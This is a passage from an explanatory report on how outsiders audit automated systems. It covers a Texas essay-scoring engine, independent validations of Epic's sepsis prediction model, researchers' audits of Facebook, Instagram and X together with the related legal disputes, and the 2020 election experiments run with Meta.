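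School districts have had a few ways to check the results. In 2024 the agency let them see answers that had scored zero, and it defended the zeros by saying that students had gone off topic or had not answered the question. Districts can also ask for a human to rescore a test. Dallas requested this for 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The year before, the figure was about 43%, according to ATPE's *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, a post by a Texas teachers' association.

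These percentages are not error rates for the engine, because districts presumably send in the tests they think deserve a higher score, and two human readers would also disagree about some of them. A statewide review raised the scores of about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, but the agency told The Texas Tribune that the engine had scored none of the regraded answers, which were short typed entries such as a number or a word. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas, found the rescoring results worrying but not decisive. He was more concerned about whether the state would keep monitoring the engine and report problems before districts complained.

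None of these routes is an independent test. A district can challenge its own students' scores, but it cannot run essays of its choice through the engine, as Perelman could for the price of a GRE practice test. Lori Rapp, superintendent of a district near Dallas, told The Texas Tribune (2024) that districts had not seen in enough detail how the programming worked. Other states may offer outsiders more. The Texas agency already compares human and machine scores as part of its own checks. If it published the results every year, broken down by student group, as ETS did for the GRE in 2012, outsiders could look for the same kind of gaps without access to the engine.

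## A hospital sepsis alert tested by its customers

Hospitals have been able to test the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI product, far more thoroughly than Texas school districts can test an essay-scoring engine. The model is part of the electronic health record software sold by Epic Systems. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

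Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing. Epic designed the model to warn them.

### What the model does and what Epic disclosed

The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It adds up weighted measurements from the patient's health record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes, and a high enough score triggers an alert to staff. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, chose 6.

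Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations. Epic's internal documents gave the model an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that, according to Epic, customers could read the model's accuracy figures and notes on training on a customer website, and hospital administrators could see the full formula. Researchers at Michigan objected that such documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed. Both statements can be true, since a company can share documents only with its customers.

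The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Pick one patient at random who develops sepsis and one who does not. The AUC is the chance that the first has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½P(S₁ = S₀)

S₁ is the score of the patient with sepsis and S₀ is the score of the patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is and where the hospital sets the alert threshold, so an AUC of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of alerts are correct.

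### The Michigan test

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the model, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared its scores with the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met the criteria the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to track sepsis, or had a diagnosis code together with two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ failure, all within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

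The AUC was 0.63. At Michigan's alert setting, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), about 843 of which involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they would have needed 109 assessments per case if they reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

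The absence of an alert was also weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It said the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also reports Epic's claim that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

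The threshold affects the number of alerts but cannot explain the low AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Raising the threshold would also have made the model miss more than 67% of cases. Michigan used a threshold of 6 for its alerts, which was within Epic's suggested range.

A better argument for the model is that 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time scored high enough for an alert. The researchers used the same number as evidence against the model, because it was only 7% of all sepsis cases. There was one such patient for every 38 flagged stays. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long each assessment takes and how much earlier treatment helps, and the researchers measured neither.

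Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A model with a poor AUC could still help if its alerts prompted staff to act faster, so this result does not contradict Michigan's. But an association in one health system is weak evidence that the model caused the reduction.

### Why the figures differed

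Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. Singh said that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. He thought this definition was imprecise and less useful to hospitals and patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

The model's AUC can vary considerably with the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the model on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

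The patients also differed. Michigan was not among the three organisations whose data Epic had used to build the model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a study of nine hospitals found the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model at four health systems using the same definition of sepsis. Its AUC ranged from 0.65, close to Michigan's 2021 result, to 0.84, slightly above Epic's range, so differences between hospitals alone could produce a gap as large as the one in dispute.

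The Epic model's score may also rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. That doctor may order antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a test for lactate, which rises when organs are short of oxygen. These orders go into the health record, and the model's inputs include antibiotics. A prediction based on them improves the AUC but gives the doctor no new information.

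Kamran and colleagues measured the effect using 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
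| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same hospital, model and definition of sepsis. Before doctors had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, the first of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria, so a test that includes predictions made up to that later point still credits the model with many cases that doctors had probably noticed. Kamran and colleagues report that the 2021 study used the later cut-off, so its figure of 0.63 may overstate how well the model works as an early warning.

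Part of the drop, but not all of it, probably occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes any model less accurate. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model of their own that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they applied the earlier cut-off, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The study covered only one medical centre, and doctors may order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. Epic responded that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

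These studies cannot show how much each cause contributed to the original gap, because none of them repeated Epic's calculation on Epic's development data. The causes also overlap, because Epic's definition counted sepsis as starting when the doctor responded. The model was therefore partly learning to predict what doctors would do.

### Why the hospital could run the test

The Michigan researchers did not need data from Epic because the hospital had kept the scores the model gave patients throughout their stays. The hospital also had records showing who developed sepsis and when doctors placed each order. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the later study could also use existing scores. The hospital's own ethics board approved that study, and its funders included the National Science Foundation and Cisco's research arm.

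This gave the researchers much more than a critic gets from a GRE practice account: tens of thousands of real cases, the product's output for each one, and the outcome. They could choose their own definition of sepsis and rerun the analysis with a different cut-off. They did not need to see inside the model, although as customers they apparently could have looked up its formula.

An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that more complex models might make such local tests impossibly difficult. Epic's next version uses a more complex method but has not had that effect. A hospital can compare the model's scores with outcomes even if no one can follow how the model produced them.

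But customers can test a product only after installing it, and results take time. The 2021 study came out about three years after the model's release, when 170 customers were using it. Many hospitals also lack researchers who can run such tests, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them.

The hospitals that publish tests may not be typical. They are often large academic centres with very sick patients, where Epic's models tend to do worse. The published evidence could therefore make the product look less accurate than it is in an ordinary community hospital.

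### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It had started work in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, so the Michigan paper did not prompt the project. The new model combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes.

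This time, outside tests broadly agreed with Epic's figures. Epic staff told Wong and colleagues in a video meeting that the AUC had been 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before doctors had acted.

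False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital cannot simply copy another's setting.

The high AUCs also need careful interpretation because both 2026 studies included people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to rank as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, such visits made up 68% of encounters. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Comparing 0.89 with Michigan's 0.63 would therefore exaggerate the improvement. Wong and colleagues' comparison of both versions on the same patients is better evidence.

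Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which meant leaving out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Staff were receiving the alerts during the test, which could have changed when doctors ordered the cultures and antibiotics that define Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the model without showing staff the scores.

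As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Federal disclosure rules

For a short time, US rules have required vendors to tell hospitals more about such models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. The HTI-1 rule gave developers until 31 December 2024 to provide more information about their prediction tools, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), reports that certified software had to show users 31 facts about each tool, covering its funding, intended patients, training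 data, known risks, validation and performance. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

Such a label might not have revealed the problem at Michigan. Epic could have truthfully listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, because the rule required disclosure but not outside testing. But a description of the training data and validation might have led a careful buyer to ask about the billing codes.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" these requirements, which it called AI "model cards". It said they had not been shown to be clinically useful and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. ONC retreated on much of the proposal, cutting 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of 34, but it still dropped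 the model cards and the duty to manage risks. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

Hospitals will still hold their own records and scores, so those with research teams can keep testing. Smaller hospitals will lose more because, without a required label or researchers of their own, they will depend on what the vendor chooses to tell them and on studies from hospitals whose patients may be quite different.

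## Auditing social media platforms without their permission

Facebook and its rivals use automated systems to choose which posts each person sees and to catch advertisements that break the rules. The companies keep the records of those choices on their own servers, and users have almost none of them, whereas a hospital keeps the scores that Epic's model gives its patients. Outsiders have still found ways to test the platforms' systems without permission, though this often means breaking the terms of service, the contract users accept when they join.

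### Three methods

One way to audit a platform is to create test accounts that differ in a single respect, such as the holder's gender, and compare how the platform treats them. Because the researcher controls the difference, the comparison can show what causes a result. But the platform may treat a new account with no friends or history differently from a real person's account, and a few hundred tests cannot show how many users a problem affects.

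Researchers can also place test advertisements. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), Matias and colleagues had six people attempt 238 placements on Facebook before the 2018 US elections. None was about an election. Some ads were for national parks or Veterans Day events, and others were for products that a filter might confuse with a candidate. Facebook wrongly prohibited 10 of the 238 placements (4.2%) under its political advertising policy, while Google prohibited none of the ads there. Since all the ads were acceptable, the researchers could not tell whether Google was more accurate or was hardly enforcing its policy.

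A second method, scraping, uses a program to visit public pages and copy their contents. Scraping can gather millions of items, enough to estimate how common a problem is, but it cannot reveal who saw a post, why the platform showed it to them, or what the company removed before anyone saw it.

The third method relies on volunteers who install a browser extension that copies what the platform shows them and sends it to the researchers. This kind of data donation records what real people see in their own feeds, and it can also test whether a company has kept its promises. The Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch says that The Markup, a news organisation that runs such a project, reported in 2021 that Facebook was still recommending political groups six months after saying it would stop. But volunteers are few and unlikely to be typical, and the extension also copies the many posts by other people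 that appear on their screens.

Donated data can also be hard to interpret. In *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), Silva and colleagues used a machine learning model to search 38,110 donated ads from Brazil's 2018 election campaign for political ads missing from Facebook's public archive. The model flagged 835, or about 2%. But they had set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of non-political ads, which would produce about 370 false alarms. The true share may be closer to 1%.

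### The platforms' objections

The platforms' best argument is a case in which an academic misused access to Facebook. In the mid-2010s Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz app that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about their users' friends. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for $5 billion over the scandal in 2019, and the FTC then tightened an existing privacy order against the company.

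The scandal supports two of the platforms' objections. People who install a research tool can agree to share their own data, but not their friends' data. Once data has left the platform, the company has little control over who gets it next. Platforms also argue that they cannot easily distinguish an academic's scraper from a spammer's, that fake accounts deceive real users, and that outsiders with partial data reach wrong conclusions. They say researchers should use the data sets and tools the companies provide.

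The precedent fits imperfectly, however, because Kogan collected the data through a channel Facebook had built for app developers. A ban on unauthorised collection would not have stopped him at that stage. How far the privacy argument applies to an audit depends on whose data the researchers collect.

### *Sandvig v. Barr*

For years, US researchers who broke a website's terms risked prosecution as well as losing their accounts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If a website's terms determine what access is authorised, breaking them could be a crime.

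Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring websites discriminate by race or gender. They planned to invent job seekers, post fake jobs, and compare how sites such as LinkedIn and Monster ranked the candidates. The sites prohibit false information. In 2016 they and others sued the government, arguing that the threat of prosecution for breaking such rules violated their right to free speech. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section did not expect such a prosecution but testified that it was not impossible. Mislove said he worried about the risk to his students.

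In March 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that such terms are long, change often and give people too little warning to justify criminal punishment, and that treating them as criminal law would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Bates held that an outsider commits the offence only by getting past a barrier that checks who is entitled to enter, such as a password. Since the research would be legal, he dismissed the case as moot and did not decide the free speech question.

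The opinion gave researchers limited protection. It does not bind other courts, and Bates left open whether a company could sue for breach of contract or withdraw permission by sending someone a cease-and-desist letter. A platform can still close a tester's account, as chatbot makers can.

The privacy objection was weak because the job seekers did not exist. The sites' objection to deception was stronger, since real applicants might waste time on a fake job. Wilson and Mislove planned to state in every posting and profile that it was not real.

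### The NYU Ad Observatory

Seven months after the *Sandvig* opinion, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University's Ad Observatory. The project's volunteers installed an extension, Ad Observer, that copied the ads they saw on Facebook and the company's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's public Ad Library listed political ads and their sponsors but, as Techdirt's *Facebook's Threat To NYU Researchers Is A Mistake* (2020) points out, not how advertisers had targeted them. The letter gave the researchers 45 days to stop. They carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts.

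Clark (2021), a product management director at Facebook, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. Clark wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, profile links and other information, some of it not public. Some of the data was about people who had never installed the extension. Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched it, and had since offered them targeting data from the 2020 US elections in a protected setting. Clark described this data as more comprehensive than the researchers' own and said they had turned it down.

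Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". Samuel Levine, acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that it was inaccurate to suggest the order had required the ban. The order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. ITPro reports that Facebook had by then told Wired that the researchers had broken Facebook's own privacy terms, which the company had written in response to the order. Levine added that the FTC does not settle individual disputes of this kind, so he rejected one of Facebook's justifications without finding that the extension was safe.

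The best evidence on safety came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it. According to Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, the extension collected ads, targeting details and related data, but no personal posts or information about friends. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* defends Facebook's concern, arguing that friends whose information appears on a volunteer's screen never agreed to give the extension access to it. Both points can be true, because an extension may be able to read a whole page but copy only the ads. Some of the usernames Clark mentioned may also have belonged to advertisers, since an ad carries the name of the page that placed it.

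Facebook therefore had a reasonable concern about what such a tool could do, particularly after an update, but the public evidence that this one had done it was weak. Members of the U.S. Senate (2021) wrote to the company to ask what evidence it had. The data Facebook offered may well have been better for studying how campaigns target voters. But presumably it covered only ads that Facebook already knew were political, in which case it could not have shown which political ads the company had missed.

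### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

A similar project in Europe had closed a few weeks earlier. Starting in March 2020, AlgorithmWatch recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install a browser extension that copied their Instagram feeds. The data suggested that Instagram encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook, which owns Instagram and is now called Meta, denied both findings and called the research flawed, without listing the flaws. AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that it had not been able to audit the algorithm precisely.

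In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the project was breaking the ban on automated collection. It also said the project violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat to sue, closed the project on 13 July and deleted its data. It said an organisation of its size could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* reports that Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted the research to continue within its terms.

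The privacy objection was stronger here than at NYU, because an extension that studies how Instagram ranks posts needs at least some information about friends' posts, while one that studies ads does not. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted the data of people outside the project as soon as it arrived, as anyone could see from the published code. That is a substantial safeguard, but the data had still left the volunteers' browsers. The dispute ended without a court or regulator deciding whether this was lawful, because AlgorithmWatch could not afford a legal fight.

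### *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, published reports criticising how X (formerly Twitter) handled hate speech and misinformation. X sued CCDH in 2023. Its claims included breach of contract and violation of the CFAA, according to a post that Nayar co-wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports CCDH. X objected to CCDH scraping its posts and using another organisation's login for a commercial tool that analyses them. It sought compensation for the advertising it had lost after the reports came out.

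A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes the argument that the Institute and other groups made in support of CCDH, that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover losses that come only from damage to their reputation. X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case in 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

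Privacy is a weak reason to stop people from collecting posts that anyone can read, though users may not expect a stranger to compile them. X's complaint about the borrowed login was more specific, since the login gave access to a tool that was not open to the public. But X sought damages for advertisers' reactions to the reports, not for harm to its users or servers. Even if CCDH won on that point, platforms could still close scrapers' accounts or sue over costs that the scraping itself had caused.

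### The political ads that Facebook missed

Facebook requires advertisers to declare ads about social issues, elections or politics, and to say who paid for them. It keeps declared ads in the Ad Library for seven years, along with undeclared ones that it detects after they start running. An undeclared ad that Facebook fails to detect disappears from the library when it stops running, so the archive of past ads cannot show which political ads the company missed.

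In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) solved this problem by scraping the library's website, which lists ads of every kind while they are running. They aimed to visit each advertiser's page daily from July 2020 to February 2021, and checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had acted. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. In 4.2 million cases, the advertiser had declared the ad political or Facebook had detected it as political.

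The researchers counted missed ads only on the pages of candidates, parties and other clearly political advertisers. These advertisers must declare every ad they run, so the researchers did not have to decide which ads were political. To estimate false alarms, three of the researchers read 300 randomly chosen US ads that Facebook had detected as political. They judged that 166 (55%) were not political under Facebook's definition and that 65 were, and could not agree on the other 69.

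| Result for undeclared ads | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook missed a political ad | 116,963 | 62% |
| Facebook labelled a non-political ad as political | 40,191 | 21% |
| Facebook correctly detected a political ad | 32,487 | 17% |

Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, from the NYU group behind the audit, combines the first two rows into a headline error rate of 83%. That figure is uncertain because the split between the last two rows assumes that the 55% rate from 300 US ads holds for all 72,678 ads that Facebook detected worldwide. Edelson told NPR that the US problem seemed to come from crude keyword matching that was much less evident in other countries (WXPR, *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads*, 2021), so the estimated number of false alarms is probably too high. However, the calculation also counts ads that the three readers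 disagreed about as correct detections, which could make the estimate too low. Even if every detection had been right, Facebook would have been wrong about 62% of the ads in the table.

Meta replied that the findings suggested potential problems with less than 5% of all political ads. This is compatible with the audit, because most political advertisers declare their ads and leave Facebook with nothing to detect. Advertisers that were clearly political failed to declare 122,973 ads, and Facebook caught 6,010 (4.9%) of these undeclared ads. Meta's figure is therefore a fair guide to how many political ads are labeled correctly, but a poor guide to how often Facebook catches the ones that advertisers don't declare.

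The results also varied by country. Facebook missed about 1% of the ads from clearly political pages in the United States, but 34% in Argentina, 37% in North Macedonia and 45% in Malaysia. While Facebook temporarily banned political ads after the 2020 US election, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

The audit missed about a quarter of the known political ads, partly because the website would not load more than 7,800 ads for one page. It also excluded advertisers whose political ads had never been declared or detected. The largest gap is that Le Pochat and colleagues could not see ads that Facebook had stopped before they ran. The company said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US before the election because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process. Only Facebook could check how many of these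 were political. If many were, its screening as a whole was far better than the table suggests.

The researchers acknowledged that Facebook's terms might prohibit their scraping. The privacy argument hardly applies, though, because they collected ads and information about advertisers, but nothing about the people who saw the ads.

### Prices and closures

A platform can also end research access through pricing, without banning or suing anyone. Twitter used to let approved academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free through its application programming interface (API), a channel through which software requests data. It ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. In March of that year, Wired reported that packages for large users would start at $42,000 a month, more than most research groups could pay. The company was entitled to charge businesses that profited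 from its data, and serving the data costs money. But a high price does not protect users' privacy, since anyone who can pay receives the same posts.

CrowdTangle, a tool Meta had owned since 2016, showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were attracting the most reactions. Journalists and academics used it, and Le Pochat and colleagues used its lists of political pages to help find ads that Facebook had missed. Meta complained that reactions were a misleading measure, because a post can provoke many comments without reaching many people. By 2021 critics, including AlgorithmWatch in *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle*, were accusing the company of weakening the tool. Meta closed it in August 2024.

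Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better in some respects. For example, it shows how many views a post has had, which CrowdTangle did not. But researchers must apply for access through the University of Michigan and belong to an academic or nonprofit institution, which excludes most newsrooms. They must also work in a secure environment that limits what they can take away. These controls address the Cambridge Analytica problem much better than charging for access does. But Meta still decides what the library contains, as it does in the studies it runs jointly with academics, although EU law now gives some researchers a right to request more.

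Company archives can also lose data by accident. AlgorithmWatch reported that almost half of the British ads in Facebook's Ad Library disappeared days before the UK's December 2019 general election, because of what Facebook called a bug. To find a smaller gap, a researcher would need a separate record of which ads had run, collected with a scraper or from volunteers' browsers.

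## The 2020 election studies run with Meta

Scrapers and browser extensions can record what a platform shows people, but the platform can change what thousands of them see and measure the effects. During the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) let 17 outside academics design such experiments. The academics had the final say over the papers, and an independent observer followed the work for three years, so there is an unusually full record of what the company controlled.

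### Social Science One

The project grew out of Social Science One, a research programme that Facebook launched in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Academics would set the research agenda and choose which scholars received the company's data. Facebook (2018) promised that it would have no right to review or approve the scholars' findings before publication.

One of the programme's data sets covered every link that users had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017, with counts of views, clicks and reactions. Researchers had been using the data for two years when Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed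 data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data included only about half of Facebook's US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings.

The mistake made Facebook look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. In the original data, 10% of clicks in December 2018 went to fake news. The figure fell to 7% once Facebook restored the missing users, who clicked on fake news much less often. Even 7% was too high for Facebook as a whole, because fake news is more likely than other content to pass the threshold of 100 shares. The estimate from a separate panel run by the market research firm Nielsen was about 2.5%.

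The error was probably honest, since it hurt the company. But it shows how much approved researchers had to trust the data they were given, because Giglietto found the error by comparing that data with other figures that Facebook happened to have published.

### The terms of the 2020 project

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who both chaired Social Science One committees, led the outside team. They chose 15 others for their expertise and their earlier involvement with the programme. Meta could not veto their choices. Meta paid for the study, but neither the academics nor their universities took money from the company.

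*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail who did what. Meta collected the data from its platforms, and NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Meta's researchers wrote the code that turned raw records into usable tables and did most of the initial analyses. The academics checked the code and sometimes wrote it. They inspected anonymised samples or summary results while a Meta researcher shared a screen. Where possible, they also repeated the analyses on anonymised data inside Meta's secure system. They did not get the raw records of individual users.

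The team registered its hypotheses and methods on 23 September 2020, the day before the experiments began, and kept the plans private until the papers came out. Registration lets readers check whether researchers have dropped an inconvenient result, as the FDA's register of drug trials does. Allcott and colleagues list where they departed from their plan, including one analysis they skipped for lack of time.

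Each paper had a few "core authors", all academics, who had the final say over its plan and text. Meta's researchers were co-authors and could comment on drafts. Before any analysis, the company reviewed the proposed studies for legal, privacy and feasibility problems. Before publication, it could ask for changes only to protect confidential information or people's identities. Facebook (2020) stated that it had no veto over publication. The company had reserved less control for itself in 2018, but the academics still had far more freedom than ETS had offered Perelman.

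But "confidential" can cover more than users' privacy. Allcott and colleagues had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram. Meta considered those figures sensitive business information and released them only as multiples of the average. Withholding the minutes did little harm to a paper about political advertising, but it would matter more in a study of whether people use the platforms too much.

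### Three experiments on the news feed

The first papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments in which Meta changed people's feeds for three months around the election. Meta recruited participants through notices at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 193,880 Facebook users agreed to take part, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a changed feed or the usual one and surveyed their political attitudes.

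*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the algorithm's ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), also led by Guess, removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Meta ranked posts lower in the feed if they came from friends, groups or pages that seemed to share the user's politics.

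| Facebook feed | Content from like-minded sources | Content from sources with opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

People with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. Removing reshared posts reduced the political news in people's feeds, including news from untrustworthy sources. It also left them knowing less about the news, though this may not hold for Facebook users in general.

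None of the three changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight sets of attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough for the researchers to rule out an effect of 0.12 or more on any of the eight.

The experiments are good evidence that these three changes would not have quickly made Americans less polarised in late 2020, but much weaker evidence that Facebook had not helped to polarise them in the first place. Most participants had presumably used Facebook for years, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that a three-month experiment cannot measure effects that had built up before it began. For ethical reasons, they also reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and an increase might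 polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them. Opinions may also be especially hard to shift during a bitter election campaign.

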